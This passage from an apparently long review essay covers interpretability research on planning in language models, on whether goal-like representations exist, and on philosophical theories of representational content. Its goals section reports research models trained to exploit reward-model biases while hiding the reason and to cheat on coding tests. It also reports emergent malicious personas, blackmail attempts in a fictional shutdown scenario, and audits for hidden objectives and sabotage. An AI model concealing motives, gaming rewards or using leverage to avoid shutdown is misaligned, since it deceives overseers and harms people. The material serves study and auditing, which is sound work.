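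The other models encode the rhyme at the line break but do not depend on that encoding; they can attend back to the rhyme word later. This may also be why Nanda and colleagues did not find rhyme planning with the J-lens in Qwen 3.6 27B, although Nanda suggested other possible reasons.

Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect on word choice in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mainly affected the words near the end of the second line.

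Even in Gemma-3-27B, the patching result establishes only forward planning. It shows that the line break controls the rhyme, but not that it shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. The heads also copy information from a word the model has already read, so they may store the sound to match rather than a chosen word. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, found features for particular words in Claude.

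### Information about later steps in grammars and mazes

Other studies measure how quickly information about the future fades with distance. For *Internal Planning in Language Models*, researchers trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-3 on several kinds of text. They compressed all the activations on a prompt into one code, and the final-layer state at each later token into another. They then estimated the mutual information between the two codes:

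$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure is zero if the prompt code $A$ reveals nothing about the later code $B$, and is larger the more $A$ narrows down $B$. The researchers divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the curves show how fast information fades but not how much there is.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the model read a list of connections between numbered nodes and wrote a route from a start node to a goal. For routes with two intermediate nodes, the activations held more information about the second node than about the first. For routes with four, the information stayed high along the whole path.

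The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. But the second node on a short route has to be one of the goal's neighbours, and the prompt lists those. The prompt's activations could therefore narrow down the candidates for that node before the model had found a route.

The same study tested whether models represent paths they do not take. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. These models solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones.

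The conclusion that the model considered both routes before choosing combines three claims that *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model actively works out that future, and that the result influences its choice. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

Sion's own experiments show how easily a decoder can reconstruct an unchosen path from other information. In the first, a probe identified the unchosen continuation for both prompts in a pair 2% of the time, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice did so 19.5% of the time. A second experiment was flawed because knowing which candidate the model chose could reveal the unchosen one by elimination.

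In the third, Sion built pairs of symbolic worlds in which the model made the same choice and the representations of two unchosen candidates were identical. The worlds differed only in the rules that determined which candidate led onwards. A decoder given only the choice and those representations would give the same answer in both worlds, so it could be right at most half the time. The actual probe also received the model's state before its answer, but its accuracy was only 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Sion notes that a null result like this limits what that probe could find and does not show that the model represented no alternatives.

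### Looking ahead in chains of thought

Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering. To study how much of it they work out in advance, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on two models across 12 tasks. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning to approximate an upper bound on planning.

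In the parity task, a model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It counts the digits one by one in its chain of thought. The table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the right answer after each of the last three steps, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | All digits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
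| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The result shows that the models do not compute the answer early and then write out steps they no longer need. But it is a narrow test of planning, because any remaining digit can change the parity, so a partial count reveals little about the answer. A model could encode a clear plan to count every digit and still produce this curve. The researchers' term "myopic" therefore fits how the models represent future results better than how they represent a procedure.

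On questions about general knowledge and common sense, probes could often predict the model's final answer within the first few tokens of its chain of thought. These early predictions were nearly always less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret them as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a hidden chain of reasoning.

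Probes for upcoming tokens showed a decline similar to the one Ma and Rui found. In the trained model, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth. Accuracy declined less on tasks like parity, where the written steps follow a regular pattern. The same is true of the sequence of even numbers, where a probe can identify distant tokens because the text is predictable.

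Probes could also predict the length of the reasoning in the parity task, but that length is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which is already available to the model. The predictions were much less reliable in a task where the length of the reasoning depended on the distance between two points in a graph.

### Story events in newer models

A model might not represent which word comes eight tokens later but still represent what kind of event will happen next. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on more recent open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3.1. They gave four models the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 2,000 stories. A separate language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, or in the surrounding world. An event could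 have more than one label.

At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. For at least the next four events, the probes in every model beat a baseline based only on how common each label was. The text between adjacent events averaged 344 characters, so the fourth event was well over a thousand characters ahead, much farther than any of the token probes reached.

However, the story so far also contains clues to what will happen. Jung and colleagues therefore also trained text predictors on embeddings of the preceding text (numerical summaries produced by a separate model). The probes significantly outperformed both main text predictors on the next event in all four models, but not on any later event. The models may have represented only the current situation, such as an unresolved quarrel, and a probe could infer from that that more conflict is likely. A better text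 predictor might also remove the probes' advantage on the next event.

The researchers then turned the probe for changes in relationships between characters into a steering direction and added it throughout the story. In OLMo 3.1, strong steering raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and equally strong steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma 4, where the probes had been most accurate, steering in either direction reduced the share and often made the text degenerate, so accurate probes did not guarantee control over the story. Because the researchers steered at every token, the OLMo result does not show that the model had planned any particular event. The steering may only have made relationships a more likely subject at each point in the story.

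### Why the horizons differ

The distances vary partly because studies look for different kinds of future content, such as a specific word, a rhyme sound, a node on a path or a type of event. These differ greatly in how uncertain they are, so the distances are not directly comparable. A broad property of a story is easier to predict a thousand characters ahead than an exact token is at eight.

Tasks also differ in how much preparation they require. A model can't reliably choose "an" without some information about the noun. It can often start a line of verse and look back at the rhyme word later, so it needs an early plan less. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common and matter most for their training loss. Maar and colleagues' results fit this, since the attention heads that carried information about the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B contributed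 little when it answered questions.

Differences between models are harder to explain. Larger models generally plan more, but Llama-3.1-70B makes no measurable use of the line break, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Gemma-3 models split a comma and a line break into two tokens, while the other models use one. This can't fully explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma-3 models show no handoff.

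Training can also change how much of the future a probe can read. *LightMTP* (2026) covers methods that train a model to predict several later tokens as well as the next one. These methods made later tokens easier to decode from the last layer, but pushing this far enough eventually made next-token prediction worse. The study measures the trade-off as an anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost}=\frac{\text{decline in next-token prediction}}{\text{gain in prediction of later tokens}}$$

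This figure was about a hundred times higher for two existing methods than for the best version of the new one. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, similar training barely extended the horizon on the artificial grammar, though it raised accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85%.

Probes tend to overstate planning, because they can predict later text from the prompt or from regularities in the text. Patching a single position can understate it, because the model may keep the same information elsewhere. Injecting a direction can create a plan that the model would not have formed. Ma and Rui acknowledge this problem in their own work, because their patches also insert information from another run. Suppressing a naturally active feature avoids this problem, so the change from "rabbit" to "habit" is especially useful evidence.

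No study covered here has tested both conditions for latent planning on the newer models that Jung and colleagues used, which are only mid-sized open models. The strongest models of late 2026 could plan further ahead than a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason to expect this. In ordinary pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its mistakes, so it may benefit more from planning.

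## Have goal-like representations been found?

A planned rhyme word is a small target. The model writes towards "rabbit" for one line and then has no more use for it. The goals that worry safety researchers would last longer and affect many kinds of action. Suppose a model has the goal of staying in operation. A researcher looking inside it could find at least three different things:

- a feature for the topic, which activates on any text about shutdowns, including a news report about a power station
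- a representation of a target state, such as the model still running next week
- a state that persists from one situation to the next and makes the model choose whatever action it expects to keep it running

Only the last of these is a goal in the full sense. A model can represent a target state merely because it predicts that state, or because its recent input describes someone else's plan.

### Why an active concept is not yet a desire

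The philosopher Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a goal requires more than active concepts. The concepts must combine into a proposition, which can be true or false. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model must also have some attitude to the proposition. For example, it could believe that a war has broken out, have a war as its goal, or suppose that there is one to reason about what would follow.

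Having a goal in this sense doesn't require a mind. In Chalmers's example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. The thermostat uses the two numbers differently, since the first tracks the room's temperature and the second determines when the heating comes on. By Chalmers's rough test, a system desires an outcome in this sense if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about, assuming its beliefs were true.

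This makes goals harder to find than facts. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples with known labels. The positions of black discs on a game board can be checked directly, but there is no independent record of a model's goals. An SAE needs no labels, but it is better at finding single concepts than whole propositions, and its features may not be concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that activates when the model is sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature may therefore reflect a trait of the model rather than a goal it represents.

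Other philosophers look at how a state affects action. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. Iwan Williams's *Intention-like representations in language models?* compares two kinds of representation with human intentions. One is the function vector, which carries a task inferred from examples, and the other is the feature for an upcoming output, such as a planned rhyme word.

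*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises the five criteria Williams uses for intentions. An intention functions to make the world match its content, can concern the distant future, can have abstract content that many different actions would satisfy, commits the agent to some degree, and plays a part in larger plans. Williams finds evidence for the first three, although the most distant content was only about ten tokens ahead. Commitment is more doubtful, because a rhyme word that the model does not choose can still influence what it writes.

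Friedman and Duede question that last argument because people also keep a plan B in mind, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. The influence of the unchosen word could reflect either weak commitment or sensible planning. They conclude that researchers need to observe a system's behaviour across many contexts before they can tell what its internal states are for.

### A goal square in a grid world

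Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from open floors to mazes.

The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the agent wasn't following a simple habit, such as always heading for the same corner. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

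The key also distracted the agent when the key had no use. With the door removed, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

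The researchers trained a small neural network as a probe to predict whether a cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its inputs were the cell's coordinates and activations from the last few tokens before the model began its reasoning. The probe was right for about 70% of cells. It did best on the 11×11 grids, at 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded map was imprecise, but even on the largest grids, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

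The researchers then tested whether the agent's mistakes were consistent with the map decoded from it. On average, 82.5% of its steps were optimal on the decoded map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, so some failures may come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong steps look right. The real grid also predicted the agent's steps slightly better than the decoded map did, since about 87% of the steps were optimal on the real grid.

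Another probe tried to read the next ten moves all at once. Its score for a plan of length $N$ was the share of cases in which it got all of the first $N$ moves right:

$$\Pr\left[\hat a_1=a_1,\dots,\hat a_N=a_N\right]$$

Before the model reasoned, the best probe identified the first move 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing among four directions. After the model reasoned, the probe identified the first move 66.5% of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more moves. The decoded map's accuracy also fell from 75% to 60%. Reasoning thus seems to make these activations represent less about the layout and the longer route, and more about the next step.

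However, a probe can do better than random guessing even if the model has not planned its moves. If the probe detects that the goal is far to the right, it can predict "right" several times in a row and often be correct. Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the probe to check that it was not solving the maze itself, and the largest probe did not consistently do best. This makes it less likely that the probe was solving the maze, but it doesn't rule out that the probe was predicting moves from the goal's direction alone.

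Decoding the goal's location does not settle whether the model represents it as a goal. The map in the prompt marks the goal, so a model that reads the map well will represent that location whether or not it is trying to get there. The same probe also decodes the agent's position, which is not a goal. A probe could presumably decode the key's location in both versions of the door task, although fetching the key is a subgoal in only one.

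Interventions could help settle this, but the researchers' preliminary ones had limited success. They copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Patching a single layer at the chat-template tokens, the kind of token they had probed, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the map tokens or the token just before the action. Patching every layer at the map tokens is close to giving the agent a different map.

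### Lens readouts from two misaligned models

A stronger candidate for a goal would be an internal state that appears when the prompt does not mention the goal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two such cases in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say.

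Marks and colleagues had trained one of the models to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to its recipes and hid the reason from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, whether the prompt asked for a recipe, asked about the model itself, or asked "What is 17 times 23?". In a comparison model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt.

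This representation persists across situations, as a goal should. But its presence during mental arithmetic, where there was no bias to exploit, does not show that it selects actions. The model had also learned facts about reward models and their biases, so the words could reflect its beliefs about its training rather than a desire to please the reward models.

The other model was first trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers, and made its reply begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a normal model, it showed words like "code" and "request".

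The suspicious words were already common after the model had read the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and later safety training weakened them. They did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding. Their early appearance suggests that reading about cheating was enough to make the model associate itself with cheating. The increase during reinforcement learning fits a growing disposition to cheat, but it could also mean that this association became stronger.

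Gurnee and colleagues ran a causal test on an ordinary model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to decommission it and is having an affair. Before the model replied, the lens showed words such as "survival", "threat" and "leverage", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words.

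| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model's assessment of its situation therefore affected what it did. By Chalmers's distinction, that assessment is closer to a belief than to a goal. The test did not remove the "survival" or "leverage" representations, so it does not show whether they contributed to the blackmail.

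### How post-training and reflection change the readouts

Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave both kinds of model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and said the pain was gone. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the post-trained model's readout showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message. At the same point, the base model's readout showed "pain" and "feels", whatever the dose. The base model gave similar answers in these comparisons, but tended to represent such reactions only once it began to reply.

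Another experiment concerned something closer to a desire. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made its answer begin with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more so than in the base model or when the answer began with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. It seems to have represented a conflict with its preference without acting on the preference.

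The best evidence that such representations can guide behavior comes from the reflection training described earlier, which made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest about fabricated software bugs. A second test used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt told the model to deceive the user, for instance by exaggerating a legal risk to increase fees. Training lowered the model's average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instruction. Removing the directions for 63 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23. Removing them also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect was not specific to the training.

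These representations influenced the model's behavior in two different settings, even though no one asked it to reflect. This is stronger evidence of a goal than a readout alone. But the researchers removed many directions together, and words like "ethical" and "honestly" do not specify an outcome to bring about. The representations could instead encode a standard for judging actions, or the kind of character the model is playing.

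### Persona directions

Studies of personas support the idea that character can control behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o narrowly, on insecure code or on bad advice about a subject such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of these models suggested robbing a bank.

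To find out what had changed, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the original model's activations. For each feature $i$, they compared its average activation before and after the harmful training:

$$\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Steering with each of the 1,000 features that had the largest increases identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activated on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role.

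Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced such answers in the misaligned models. The feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the standard test detected no misalignment.

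The researchers chose the features partly for their steering effects, so successful steering was expected. The same features also worked in models trained on different subjects, which is more informative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned many characters from its training text, and that harmful training amplifies those that would give bad answers. A "bad boy" persona even appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models with similar training. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. That fits a change of character better than a deeply held aim, though it does not rule out an aim that is easy to remove.

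Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters more broadly in three open models. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations as it answered the same 240 questions. They then subtracted the average over roles from the average for the model's default behaviour:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

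Here $R$ is the number of role averages that met the paper's standard for role-playing. The resulting direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lay towards the Assistant's end of this direction, while roles such as bard and ghost lay towards the other end.

Steering away from the Assistant end of the axis made the models more willing to take on other identities. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Models also drifted away from that end in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable.

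The main directions were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, so they may come from ordinary text rather than assistant training. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers fed the base model answers written by the post-trained model, and two related models may well represent the same text similarly.

A persona direction meets two of the requirements for a goal, since it can last through a conversation and influence many answers, but it does not specify a target. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. These patterns are ways of behaving, and they do not show that the model was choosing actions for their expected results.

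### How often do audits find a hidden objective?

Audits test whether an investigator can discover a behaviour that someone else trained into a model. In the original audit of the model that exploits reward-model biases, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the exercise with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent's success rate was only 13%, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

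In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and combined each with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

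| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Making the model begin its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a varied set of prompts written by a second AI model, and none of these tools examines the activations of the model being studied. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

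Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations instead. On models whose training explicitly penalised confessions, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

Agents investigating a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation identified this trait in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE found features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which indicated the topic but not the model's position. The agents learned its position by asking about AI policy until a bias appeared. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE pointed to competitive programming, but the agents did not work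 out what the model was doing.

Models that do not hide their behaviour seem easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The auditor did not flag either of the two harmless models.

An audit can succeed by discovering a model's behaviour without finding a goal inside the model. Many of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues used, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, do not require a goal. A failed audit is also weak evidence that a model has no internal goal, because agents sometimes had the relevant evidence but did not interpret it correctly.

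### Topic, character or goal?

Most of these results have a simpler explanation than a goal. "Reward" and "bias" may mark a topic that the model associates with itself, and the toxic persona feature may represent a type of character. Such representations could still be harmful, because a model that plays a villain can do real damage and a character can have its own goals. But the goal explanation and the simpler ones predict different behaviour when the usual action stops producing the usual result.

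Researchers could test this with the model that adds chocolate to recipes by convincing it that reward models have started to penalise chocolate and favour walnuts. The following predictions assume that the model's representation of "reward" and "bias" mainly drives its behaviour.

| If the representation is | After the news about walnuts | After removing the representation |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | The model may mention reward models, but its recipes need not change | It mentions reward models less, and its recipes stay the same |
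| A character who likes adding chocolate | It keeps adding chocolate | It adds chocolate less often |
| The goal of pleasing reward models | It switches to walnuts | It no longer follows the reward models' preferences |

The test should also cover tasks unlike recipes, because a model could learn a new habit about walnuts without having any general goal. After removing the representation, the researchers would need to check that the model still encoded what reward models score highly. Otherwise they might have removed that belief and left the goal intact. This check could be difficult if the same directions encode both the belief and the goal.

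Changing a goal representation would be more convincing evidence than removing one. In the grid world, researchers could edit the representation to specify a new target location while leaving the map in the prompt unchanged. If the representation encodes the agent's goal, the agent should head for the new location from any starting point, go around walls, and fetch a key only when a door is in the way. It should also still read the map correctly and be able to report where the original goal square was.

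## Are the features about the world or only about text?

The agent in the grid world received its map as text, and most of what a language model has learned about Baghdad came from sentences that people wrote. Even if a researcher showed that a feature responds to Baghdad in every language and that the model uses it, it would still be unclear whether the feature represents the city or only the way people write about it. That question lay behind the forum dispute over whether knowing Iraq's capital is proximal or distal. Philosophers had already faced the same problem when they tried to explain what a frog sees.

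### A frog and a fly

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark, usually a fly, moves across its view. Light reflected from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and that pattern activates a brain state that triggers the tongue. The brain state carries information about every step in this chain, so it could represent food, a small dark moving thing, or the pattern on the retina. What it represents determines what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is wrong if it means "food" but correct if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

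The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever always causes it, cannot account for misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. Since a fox caused the belief, the theory implies that the belief means "a cat or a small fox", which makes it true. The same happens with any other error, because whatever caused it becomes part of the content.

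Teleological theories add the idea of a function, usually understood as what evolution or learning selected something to do. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, because that is why hearts exist. Similarly, a brain state can have the function of carrying information about flies, even though it sometimes fails to do so.

But functions do not automatically single out one link in the chain. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ obtains and, given normal background conditions,

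$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

A state then represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Dretske illustrated a problem for this view with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found low oxygen by following the field. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content.

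Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signals that its state could represent instead. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them only when the state coincided with food. Light and retinal patterns do not feed frogs, so the state means "frog food here".

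Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what it evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so on this view the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. Neander rules out the retinal pattern as what is represented because the frog responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object.

The theories disagree about other cases too. In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that the state means "no predators here", even though a kimu may never have seen a predator and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by predators. Neander's theory implies that it means "red", which seems more natural,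 but the theory covers only perception. It can't explain thoughts about tomorrow, for example, because tomorrow has not caused anything. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and proposes another version of the functional approach.

### From the city to the feature

The causal chain behind a Baghdad feature is longer than the one behind the frog's state that detects flies. The city shaped what people saw and believed, they wrote about it, and a model trained on their texts formed the feature, which tokens in a prompt later activate. A fly is normally present when the frog's state becomes active, but people can type "Baghdad" when they are nowhere near the city. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write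 about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so a word is poor evidence that the thing it names is present.

The philosophers developed these theories for animals, but one can try to extend them to a language model.

| Theory | The frog's state represents | A Baghdad feature would represent |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new signs of the same thing | Something beyond a fixed list of tokens, if the model can learn new names for the city |
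| Millikan | Food | Whatever the feature must match for later layers to succeed at what training rewarded |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Whatever training selected the model to respond to by means of the tokens |

Under all three, a sufficiently general feature is unlikely to represent particular words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for eyes that activates on the word in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiley face, and on code that draws eyes. No single word or spelling could explain all of these activations.

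A feature can be independent of any particular word and still represent only a pattern in text, such as "this passage is about Baghdad". Beckmann and Queloz present the sceptic's argument, which is based on compression. To predict text efficiently, a model needs internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. It would have these variables whether or not they were about anything, so finding one that correlates with Baghdad does not show that it refers to the city. Under the functional theories, whether it does depends on what training selected the feature to do.

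### Two conditions for reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually takes one castaway's place. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it does not seem to mean anything when it sends the signal for "coconut".

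Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) considers a harder version in which the castaways never notice that the octopus is replying. Even then, many people would say that the octopus's messages mean something only to the castaways.

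Coelho Mollo and Millière reject this conclusion for language models. They distinguish several things researchers call "grounding". For example, a system can link its vector for a word to its vector for a picture, but that only connects one representation to another. The relevant kind here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but argues the problem remains unsolved.

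In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition, a connection to the world, is arguably fairly easy to meet because the connection can be indirect. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model can be connected to uranium in the same way. But unlike people, who also have some direct contact with the world, a text-only model depends on people's words for everything.

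The second condition is harder, since pre-training rewards only the prediction of tokens. They offer two ways a model might meet it. The first is further training on human preferences. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more factually accurate one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then reduces the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

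Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the judges chose, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities the model gives an answer now and before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Training makes accurate answers more likely, so it favours internal states that help to produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts. The states can have this function even though the model sometimes makes mistakes, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

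The second way is pre-training alone. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world. If writers can phrase each of 1,000 facts in 10,000 ways, a model could memorise ten million sentences, or it could learn the 1,000 facts and some general rules for phrasing them. Learning the facts and rules takes much less capacity, so training should favour internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about this argument and expect it to apply only in limited domains, such as board games.

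The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd for preference training to determine whether a system refers to things, because it is a marginal step and pre-training accounts for most of what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, since a simple organism can represent its surroundings and a very capable system might represent nothing.

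### Does training reward truth or belief?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) challenges the claim more directly. It accepts the functional approach for the sake of argument but denies that current models have the right history of selection. It concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

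This objection is serious because, in the formula above, facts affect the loss only through the judges' choice of $y_w$. If every judge believes something false about Baghdad, training rewards the false answer as strongly as it would a true one. A feature that tracked the judges' beliefs would then lower the loss more than one that tracked the facts about the city.

However, the same reasoning could prove too much. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favoured this response because those things were usually food. Similarly, if the judges' beliefs are usually true because they looked up the answers, their accuracy partly explains why training favoured some internal states over others. Millikan's and Neander's theories would then disagree about the model in almost the same way as they do about the frog. Millikan's could count the city as the content,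 while Neander's would be less likely to, because the model responds only to what the judges prefer.

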